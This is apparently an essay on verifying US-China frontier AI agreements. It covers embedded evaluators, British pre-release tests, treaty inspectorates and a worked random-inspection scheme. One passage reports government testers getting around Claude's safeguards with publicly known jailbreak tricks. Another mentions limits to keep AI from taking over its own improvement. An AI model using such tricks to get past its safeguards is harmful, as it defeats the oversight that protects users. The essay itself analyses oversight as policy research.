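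The American government's own access is voluntary too. An executive order signed in June lets federal officials vet the most advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before release, but Newsday (2026) reported that developers may decline to take part. The government had not published the details of this framework by September, when the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), organised by Americans for Responsible Innovation, asked Trump to publish them.

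All this makes it harder for Washington to offer inspections to other countries. A president who relies on companies' goodwill to see their models can hardly promise Beijing that Chinese officials will see them. Congress would probably have to pass a law first. The obstacle can be overcome, since the INF Treaty got Soviet inspectors to the gates of a Utah plant owned by Hercules, a private company. But Hercules was a defence contractor that depended on government orders, while Anthropic and OpenAI have far more customers and far more secrets to protect.

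### Why a private evaluator is no substitute for a foreign one

Embedded evaluators and state inspectors may look at the same files, but they work for different organizations. An evaluator from METR answers to METR's managers and is bound by its agreement with the company. A foreign ministry's inspector answers to a government, which may use a finding to impose sanctions and may also want the company's secrets for its own developers.

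To Chinese officials, the private arrangements also look like Americans checking Americans, which is similar to Moscow's old complaint about Euratom. METR's criticism of Anthropic is some evidence of independence, but a Chinese official can't know what METR left out, or whether the American government asked it to. The accord also covers only American companies, so American officials learn nothing from it about laboratories in Beijing or Hangzhou.

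The evaluators may still be useful to a future inspectorate. They are finding out how long it takes to understand a developer from the inside, which documents are informative and which redactions make a report worthless. They are also training people. If governments wanted inspectors who could recognise a disguised training run, former embedded evaluators would be among the few candidates, although a rival might object that they had spent years working alongside the companies' staff.

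### British officials and American models

Britain comes closest to inspecting another country's AI developers. Its AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests advanced models. In November 2024 the institute and its American counterpart published the results of joint pre-release tests on a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The next month they did the same for OpenAI's o1. They tested whether each model could help with biological research, cyberattacks and software development. They also tried to get around Claude's safeguards with publicly known tricks, and mostly succeeded.

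British officials examined unreleased American AI models and published some of what they found, which few governments have ever allowed foreigners to do. But they needed the companies' consent, because British law gave them no power to require the tests. They also couldn't learn from testing a model how many chips its developer had, what else the developer was training, or whether it had kept a better model to itself.

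In the same month, testers from the United States, Britain and Singapore tested Meta's Llama 3.1 in the first joint exercise by a wider network of national institutes. Meta had already published the model's weights, so anyone with enough chips could run it, and the question of consent did not arise. Exercises like this help countries make their test results comparable, which an agreement would need, but they don't show whether a company would let several governments examine a model it wanted to keep secret.

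Britain is also one of America's closest intelligence partners, and an American company risks much less by showing a model to British officials than to Chinese ones. The case is therefore better evidence about inspection by friendly outsiders than about inspection by rivals. A small country with good testers could, in principle, get the same access and tell others what it found. But it would have to stay on good terms with the companies, which might make it reluctant to publish bad news.

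Private evaluators already have some ties to foreign governments. METR says it works with the British institute as a partner. This is probably harmless, but a Chinese negotiator would want to know what information the two share.

| Who examines | Who gives permission | What they examine | Who receives the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | The company | Internal tools and documents, staff | The public, after redactions |
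| Federal officials | The company | Models, up to a month before release | The American government |
| British institute, 2024 tests | The company | Models before release | The two governments, the company and, in part, the public |
| Inspectors under a treaty | The host state, in advance | Whatever the treaty allows | The other parties |

In the first three rows the company can say no.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed to

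The two leading AI states have so far promised to talk and warn each other. Their delegations discussed AI in September 2026 during trade consultations, which China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described as candid, in-depth and constructive. Trump and Xi Jinping then met at the White House and agreed on the channel for reporting AI incidents. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

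The next meeting was planned for Shenzhen in November. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described what he expected from it, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A new dialogue on superintelligence would guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The two sides would exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping humans in command of them. Bessent added that nobody should have illusions about the two countries' differences. He mentioned neither inspections nor limits that inspectors could check.

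It is unclear what the dialogue has produced since then. Shortly before the meeting, the two governments had not even said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Trump and Xi were expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

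Since each government decides what to send, the channel may carry very little. Suppose, with invented numbers, that admitting to an incident costs a government 3 in embarrassment and lost secrets, and that hiding it costs 10 if the other side finds out. With a probability *p* of discovery, it will report the incident when

3 < 10*p*

so *p* has to be above 0.3. A government that expects to get away with silence will stay silent, unless it needs the other's help to contain the damage. The channel would therefore work better if each side had some independent means of finding out what was happening in the other's laboratories. Warnings may be a first step towards verification, but they also partly depend on it.

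Exchanging testing methods could be more useful than it sounds. Argentine and Brazilian engineers spent years working out a common accounting system before either country's inspectors could use it. If American and Chinese specialists agreed on how to test a model, each side would at least understand the other's results. Each would still rely on the other to test the right model and report the results honestly.

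### Turning promises into claims that someone can check

Five days after the leaders left Shenzhen, the Safe AI Forum, which supports international cooperation on AI safety, published the paper by Shih and colleagues. Shih and colleagues, who are American, Chinese and European, ask how the two countries could verify shared commitments, and begin by turning broad goals into concrete claims that someone can check. For example, the goal that developers should keep their AI under control could become the claim that a company ran five specified tests on every model before its own staff used it. An inspector could check that claim by asking for the dates and results of the tests.

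The paper discusses oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based approaches to verifying such claims, and treats them as complementary. METR's work at Anthropic is a good example of oversight, since it relies on people who can read documents and question staff. A zero-knowledge proof that an answer came from a particular model is proof-based. Infrastructure-based methods include devices that record a data centre's network traffic and checks on where chips are.

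Inspectors, proofs and monitoring equipment fail in different ways, so it makes sense to combine them. Inspectors may notice something that nobody thought to ask about, but they will remember any secrets they see. A proof can reveal almost nothing secret, but it covers only the specific claim being checked. Equipment in the building can monitor all of a cluster's activity, but both sides have to trust it. To check the claim about the five tests, for example, an inspector might read the records, ask for proof that the tested model was the one in use, and compare the computing that the tests needed with the network's logs.

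The paper describes itself as preparation for more capable systems, which may require more ambitious measures, and calls for the two countries to develop verification methods that both can trust. It also says that finding arrangements acceptable to both sides will require work with public authorities and industry. The paper is most valuable as evidence that specialists from both countries can agree on a list of options. It doesn't bind either government, and the companies whose buildings inspectors would enter have not agreed to anything in it.

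### Should inspection come before restraint?

The diplomacy of 2026 did not really test whether the two governments would refuse to have a limit on AI inspected, because neither had proposed one for the other to accept or reject. In 1963 the superpowers had at least got as far as arguing over the number of inspection visits. Still, the year's results give some support to people who think governments will never accept this kind of inspection, since after three meetings the two presidents had a channel for alerts and a plan to exchange advice. The National Institute for Public Policy doubts that hostile states will limit any capability they consider critical, and Vaynman and Volpe call the obstacles to controlling AI insurmountable.

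Others, including Wagman, think any slowdown has to come with verification. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key to making any promise to slow down verifiable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposes that American law require embedded evaluators, risk assessments, audits, and speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He still rejects a pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build the most powerful AI first.

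Amodei supports both safety talks with China and continued limits on the chips it can buy. These are hard to reconcile because better chips are the most obvious thing the United States could offer in return for inspection, and Belfield's proposed agreement depends on that trade. Under Amodei's plan, China would have to open its laboratories while remaining short of the hardware it most wants. He could answer that selling China the chips would also give it the means to break the agreement. That is true, and it is a good reason to want inspectors in place before the chips arrive. But if Washington won't trade chips, it needs to offer something else, and reassurance about American laboratories may not be enough.

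States without leading AI companies have asked mainly for a voice in making the rules and a share of the benefits. In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on its governance, in which all members can take part. Both cover only civilian uses, and neither can demand entry to a data centre. China has courted these states. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, with an emphasis on helping developing countries gain access to AI. An organisation that shares AI could one day ask its members to open their laboratories to inspectors in return, as Euratom did with uranium. China would then have to decide whether to accept inspectors from those countries.

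## Which inspectors suit which task?

On 22 September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the European Commission, asked for tighter control of frontier AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reports that they want UN members to consider a new international body that would set standards, verify compliance, and convene states when AI passes agreed capability levels. Signatories included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain and Singapore. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign. The same day, Digital Journal covered the American president's speech to the UN General Assembly under the headline *Trump rejects international regulation of AI* (2026).

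Whoever sets up such a body will have to decide whose people it sends through the door.

### Who would inspect under the proposals made so far

Talk of an "IAEA for AI" goes back to mid-2023, when academics, companies, the Pope and the UN Secretary-General all suggested one without much detail. Belfield later made a more detailed proposal for an International AI Agency that would write safety standards, monitor whether developers follow them, and help more countries benefit from AI. It would begin with remote monitoring and later try sending its own auditors into frontier data centres, partly to check that nobody had tampered with monitoring features in the chips.

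Belfield contrasts this with an earlier plan by Robert Trager and colleagues for an International AI Organisation. That body would certify whole jurisdictions, as the International Civil Aviation Organization does, while Belfield's agency would inspect individual companies and data centres. Certifying jurisdictions makes sense if a government wants to control its own careless companies, but it is little use if the government itself might be cheating, which is what Washington and Beijing fear about each other.

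Sam Altman also wants certification, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). A forum led by the United States would certify countries, companies and safety standards, with access to frontier models and markets as leverage. China is unlikely to let a forum led by its rival certify it. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, from a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, also suggests making market access depend on compliance, but through an international body that could in time adopt verification methods.

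Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose an AI treaty organisation that would employ its own inspectors, as the OPCW does. Its technical design would be modelled on the nuclear test-ban organisation, which has a network of 337 monitoring facilities. Its monitoring network would collect power-grid data, chip export records, patterns of cloud use and any measurements companies volunteered. Inspectors would visit the most important sites routinely, and others when a state asked or the data looked odd. Some anomalies would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, so no government would have to make the accusation.

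The comparison with nuclear tests makes the network seem more capable than it would be. A seismometer in Australia can detect an explosion in Asia without anyone's permission, but no instrument there can detect a training run in China. Most of the proposed data would have to come from the inspected state or its companies, which could falsify it.

Automatic triggers would also raise false alarms. If the network checked 100 data centres every week and wrongly flagged 1% of them, it would raise about 52 false alarms a year. Inspectors who repeatedly find nothing will stop taking the alarms seriously, and the hosts will complain of harassment. A stricter trigger would cause fewer false alarms but miss more violations. Even so, an automatic trigger that works badly would be better than relying on an inspection right that nobody uses.

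The draft by Scher and colleagues assigns most inspections to the two leading AI states, the United States and China. A training run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and either side could refuse. The two countries would also interview AI researchers and place auditors in organisations whose work resembles banned research. A technical body would coordinate this work and pass everything it learned, unfiltered, to both governments.

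Any member could request a challenge inspection, but the Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would have to approve it by consensus. The draft doesn't stop a Council member from voting on an inspection in its own territory, so either country could block one. If the Council approved, the inspected state would have 24 hours to open the site. Both it and the requesting state would have to approve the inspection team, and no state would have to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year.

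This right is much weaker than the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention, where stopping an inspection takes three-quarters of the council. The two leaders could accept it because they would have inspectors at declared sites and their own intelligence services. Brazil would have neither, and if it suspected the United States of cheating, it would have to persuade the United States to allow an inspection.

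### Has anyone proposed excluded states as inspectors?

The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* (September 2026) argues that Australia could help to verify an AI agreement precisely because it has no frontier developers. A country with such developers might go easy on its own companies, or use an inspection to spy on their competitors. The article concedes that Beijing would hardly see an American ally as neutral, so it proposes that Australia contribute to a multilateral body instead of inspecting alone. Australia already has an office that handles nuclear and chemical safeguards, a young AI Safety Institute, and 160 data centres where researchers could test equipment.

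The Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* proposes a role for excluded states other than inspection. The countries most exposed to biological and cyber risks would be central in setting standards for testing and reporting, and the people who write a test largely decide what an inspector can find.

None of these proposals has national teams take turns inspecting. Rotation also has the least historical precedent of the four arrangements. Different countries have inspected the same Antarctic stations over the years, but each chose when to go, and none handed over to a successor.

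### Four kinds of inspector compared

| | Rival | Rotating national teams | Excluded states | International inspectorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical skill | High | Uneven | Low at first | Fairly high, if well paid |
| Motive to find cheating | Very strong, unless the rivals collude | Depends on whose turn it is | Strong, but afraid to accuse | Moderate |
| Motive to steal | Very strong | Depends on whose turn it is | Strong for model weights, weaker for methods | Weak, though staff may leave for industry |
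| Credibility to excluded states | Low | Fairly high, if they take turns | High | Fairly high |
| Resistance to bribery and pressure | High | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Cost | High, but rivals will pay it | Highest | Low wages, a lot of training | High |
| Survival if a great power leaves | Poor | Fair | Fair | Best |

The record supports the first row reasonably well. ABACC's engineers are good inspectors because they run similar plants at home, and Norway's inspectors could not confirm that Britain's mock weapon was a weapon. An international inspectorate's skill would depend on its pay. Sixty inspectors paid $105,000 each, the middle of the range that Andersson Sundén and colleagues give for the IAEA and OPCW, would cost $6.3 million a year. At $1 million each, well within what frontier developers pay, they would cost $60 million.

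Governments could afford that. Anthropic alone expects to spend about three times as much each year on outside evaluation. It would be harder to persuade governments to pay an AI inspector ten times what a nuclear inspector earns. Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that the OPCW loses experienced people because it limits employment to seven years, and that AI changes every six to 24 months. Longer contracts would keep experienced staff, but their knowledge of AI would go out of date unless they kept practising it.

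A rival has the best reason to look for cheating, as American behaviour towards the Soviet Union showed for decades. Excluded states also have good reason to look, but they have never used the right they have had since 1997 to demand chemical weapons inspections. The "moderate" rating for an international inspectorate is a judgement. UN inspectors searched Iraq diligently in 2002 and 2003, but an official whose budget comes from the inspected states may prefer not to find a scandal.

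The Lowy Institute is only partly right about theft. A country without a frontier developer would get little from a rival laboratory's training methods, because it lacks the chips to use them. Stolen model weights would be more useful, because it could run the model without the chips needed to train one, or pass the weights to an ally. Excluded states may therefore be safer than rivals as inspectors of a laboratory's research notes, but they are not obviously safer as inspectors of a finished model. An international inspectorate has no AI programme of its own that stolen secrets could help, but its staff will eventually look for other jobs, and the best-paid ones are with the developers they have been inspecting.

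Excluded states would give the least weight to what rivals found when inspecting each other. The British and American teams that visited Russia's biological sites reported only to their own governments, and two rivals can always agree to withhold what they find. Excluded states would find a report by other excluded states more persuasive, although Vietnam might not trust a team from the Philippines. If national teams rotated, each government could expect to see for itself eventually.

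Small countries are easier to pressure than the United States, which nobody can easily bribe. A great power can offer a small country chips, loans or protection, or threaten to withdraw them. An international inspectorate is vulnerable through its budget, as the United States' unpaid dues to the OPCW show. Scher and colleagues' draft would increase that vulnerability, because only members of the Executive Council would fund the technical body. A levy on chips would be safer. Charging $100 on each H100 would add about 0.3% to its 2025 price and raise $100 million from every million chips.

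Rotation is expensive because each new team has to learn the sites. If that takes three months and a turn lasts a year, the team spends a quarter of its time learning. Two-year turns would cut this to an eighth, and replacing a third of the team at a time would let those who stay teach the newcomers. These figures and the ranking on cost are guesses.

Mutual inspection between two countries ends when one of them leaves, as it did under New START. An international body can keep its staff, records and equipment ready for the country's return. The test-ban treaty has never entered into force, partly because the United States and China have not ratified it, yet its monitoring stations still work. But if the United States or China left an AI agreement, the remaining inspectors would lose about half of what they were set up to inspect, so "best" in the last row means only better than the alternatives.

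Scher and colleagues try to make leaving the agreement less attractive by requiring a state to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, give up or disable its large chip clusters. This might work on a small member, but nobody could make the United States or China do it. The draft's commentary mentions stronger options, such as letting each country install switches that could permanently shut down the other's clusters, or moving important data centres to third countries that could seize them. Moving the data centres would give some excluded states real power over the leaders, which is probably why neither leader would accept it.

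### Drawing ten sites from a hundred

Each kind of inspector is bad at something, so it makes sense to divide the work between them. The following regime is a hypothetical example with invented figures.

Suppose the leading AI states have declared 100 data centres between them, and inspectors visit ten each quarter, chosen at random. A forbidden project is using five of the sites. In any one round, 90 sites escape a visit. The chance that all five guilty sites are among those 90 is

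(90 × 89 × 88 × 87 × 86) ÷ (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ≈ 0.584

The inspectors therefore have about a 42% chance of visiting at least one site with a violation. Over four independent rounds, the chance rises to 1 − 0.584⁴, or about 88%.

This assumes that inspectors always recognise a violation when they see one. If they recognise it only half the time, the figures fall considerably:

| Violation | Recognised | One round | Four rounds |
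|---|---|---|---|
| Spread over five sites | Always | 42% | 88% |
| Spread over five sites | Half the time | 23% | 65% |
| At a single site | Always | 10% | 34% |
| At a single site | Half the time | 5% | 19% |

In an earlier invented example, a 20% chance of detection was enough to deter a cheat. By that standard, one round would not deter a violation at a single site, and four rounds would deter it only if inspectors were good at recognising it.

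The four-round figures also depend on evidence that lasts. A training run may take only a few weeks, so inspectors who visit in December will detect a run from March only if something has recorded what the chips were doing. Every declared site, not just the ten that inspectors visit, would need sealed recorders of the kind that Amodo and others are developing. Inspectors would then visit to confirm that nobody has interfered with the recorders or moved the chips, and to collect a sample of the records for checking.

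Inspectors can improve their odds by concentrating on the sites big enough for a forbidden run. If only 20 of the 100 are that big, they could draw five from those 20 and five from the other 80. The chance of catching a violation at a single large site would rise from 10% to 25% in one round, and from 34% to 68% over four. But small sites would get less attention. If a cheating state spread its work over five of them, inspectors would have a 28% chance of catching it in one round, down from 42%.

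Sites that inspectors have just visited should go back into the draw. Working through the whole list would cover every site in ten rounds, but an operator that had just been visited would know that no inspectors would return for more than two years.

### Who draws, who enters and who decides?

Excluded states care most about collusion between the leading states, so they should choose the inspection sites and announce the results. Collusion could hide something at either step, and neither step requires excluded states to see secrets.

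| Task | Who does it | What they learn |
|---|---|---|
| Draw the sites | A panel of 12 excluded states, chosen by lot for two years | The list of declared sites |
| Count chips, check seals and doors | A rotating team from excluded states | Chip numbers, the layout of the halls |
| Check the recorders and repeat samples of the work | The international inspectorate, with engineers from both rivals | Whether the samples match |
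| Handle model weights, code and data | The host, and sealed computers that both rivals have examined | Nothing, for everyone except the host |
| See the results | The panel and both rivals, at the same moment | Four yes-or-no answers for each site |
| Give the verdict | The panel | The same four answers |
| Search for undeclared sites | Each rival, with its own intelligence | Whatever it can find |
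| Demand another visit | Either rival, or any four members of the panel | The result of that visit |

A round would go like this.

1. Each of the 12 panel members picks a secret random number and publishes its hash, as in the choice of training segments to repeat.
2. Inspection teams fly to both countries and wait there.
3. The members reveal their numbers. A public computer program adds them together and uses the total to pick ten sites. If even one member chose its number honestly and kept it secret, the others cannot steer the result.
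4. The teams set off at once. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors should be able to reach any large cluster within 12 hours of an international airport.
5. At each site the team counts the chips and checks the seals while inspectorate staff collect encrypted records, which go to the jointly guarded facility for checking.
6. The panel receives four answers. Did the host let the team in on time? Did the chips match the declaration? Were the seals and recorders intact? Did the sampled work match the records?

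The draw has one loophole. The last member to reveal its number can work out the result beforehand and might refuse to reveal if it dislikes the result. If the others then draw again without it, a country trying to protect one site can cut that site's chance of being selected from 10% to 1%. If a member loses its seat for refusing, it can do this only once, and in public.

The chip-counters do learn things that could help an attacker, because the layout of a hall can show where it is weak. That is why they are separate from the panel and a host could cover equipment that has nothing to do with the count. They have no access to the weights or the code. The American and Chinese governments would probably also each insist on having one of their own people in the other's halls. Allowing one observer from the rival, who may watch but not measure, would be a reasonable concession, and the Chemical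 Weapons Convention already has a similar rule.

Releasing the results to everyone at once is the most important protection for excluded states. If inspectors find a broken seal in Nevada, China cannot keep the finding secret and use it to bargain for a favour.

### Would the panel have any real power?

A sceptic would say that the panel only reads results from machines the two rivals built. If both governments wanted to cheat, they could build a machine that always showed a match, and excluded states would be certifying something they could not check.

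The panel could test the machine with false records. Its technicians could train a small model, alter some of the saved copies, and mix these among the real samples. A machine that reported a match for the altered files would be faulty or rigged. The test could miss a cleverly rigged machine, which might detect the small model and give correct results only for that model. But to cheat this way, the two governments would have to cooperate closely on a complicated fraud, and engineers on either side might reveal it.

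The chip count gives the panel a second source of information, one that does not depend on the rivals' machines. An inspector from Kenya or Chile can count racks and examine a seal.

A verdict also needs consequences. Excluded states would have most influence if they could suspend something the leaders need, and a few of them supply essentials for making chips. The Netherlands, which published the appeal of the 21 countries, is home to ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. But the Netherlands relies on American protection, so it could punish a Chinese violation much more easily than an American one. The panel's verdict against the United States would mostly affect its reputation, so the sceptic is partly right.

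### Could a great power buy the verdict?

The host would certainly try to influence the panel's vote, and its chances of success depend on the voting rule. Suppose that a third of all excluded states will vote as the host wishes, and that the panel's 12 members are drawn by lot from a large number of these states. If finding the host guilty took nine votes, four friendly members could block the finding, and the host would have at least four about 61% of the time. If declaring the host compliant took nine votes, the host would need nine friendly members, which it would have about 0.4% of the time.

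The panel should therefore need a large majority to clear a state. But this rule helps the host's rival, which may have allies too. If a third of the states followed the rival, they could block the clearance of an honest host 61% of the time. The panel should therefore have a third verdict, "unresolved", which automatically leads to another visit rather than punishment. A finding of guilt should also need nine votes. Neither side could then get the verdict it wanted by buying a few votes, although either could cause many extra inspections.

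A tie would also mean another visit, whereas in Korea in the 1950s a tie meant no inspection. Choosing members by lot for short terms also helps, because a great power cannot know years ahead which governments to win over. It can still pressure all 12 once it knows who they are. A secret ballot would weaken that pressure, because a government could not prove how it voted, even to collect a bribe.

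Drawing lots may produce a panel with no member who understands AI. The four yes-or-no answers make this tolerable, but the panel would still need advisers whom it chose and paid itself. Australia's safeguards officials would be good candidates if China accepted them.

### What about the site that nobody declared?

The most serious objection is that drawing sites from a list of 100 declared data centres will never reveal an undeclared one, however many rounds there are.

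Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find sites with about 10,000 H100-class chips. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. At the rate used in earlier examples, a site with 1,000 H100s, which agencies might miss, could reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about 29 days, though a run of 10²⁶ operations would take it nearly eight years.

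Excluded states can do little to find hidden data centres, so the search must fall mainly to the rivals and their intelligence services. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests some sources that others could use as well. Data centres need many specialised parts besides chips, so the records of the companies that supply them could point to a hidden site. Inspectors could also check a new data centre's plans during construction, as the IAEA does with nuclear plants, to make sure it has no concealed rooms.

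A rival that finds a suspicious building still has to decide whether to report it, since doing so may expose its source. The regime could make this easier by hiding accusations among random visits. In each round, inspectors would also visit two large buildings not declared as data centres, such as warehouses or factories that use a lot of electricity. Normally a lottery would choose both, but either rival could confidentially give the head of the inspectorate an address to replace one of them. The host would not know whether a rival or the lottery had chosen the building, so nobody would be embarrassed if inspectors found nothing.

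Hosts would dislike having foreigners tour their factories, so the visitors should look only for racks, cooling and heavy power cables. The regime would also have to limit confidential requests, perhaps to four a year for each rival, or the rivals would use them to explore each other's industry. Eight buildings a year is a tiny share of the buildings that could hold 1,000 chips, so the random visits would hardly ever find anything on their own. They would mainly disguise visits requested by a rival that already had a good idea where to look.
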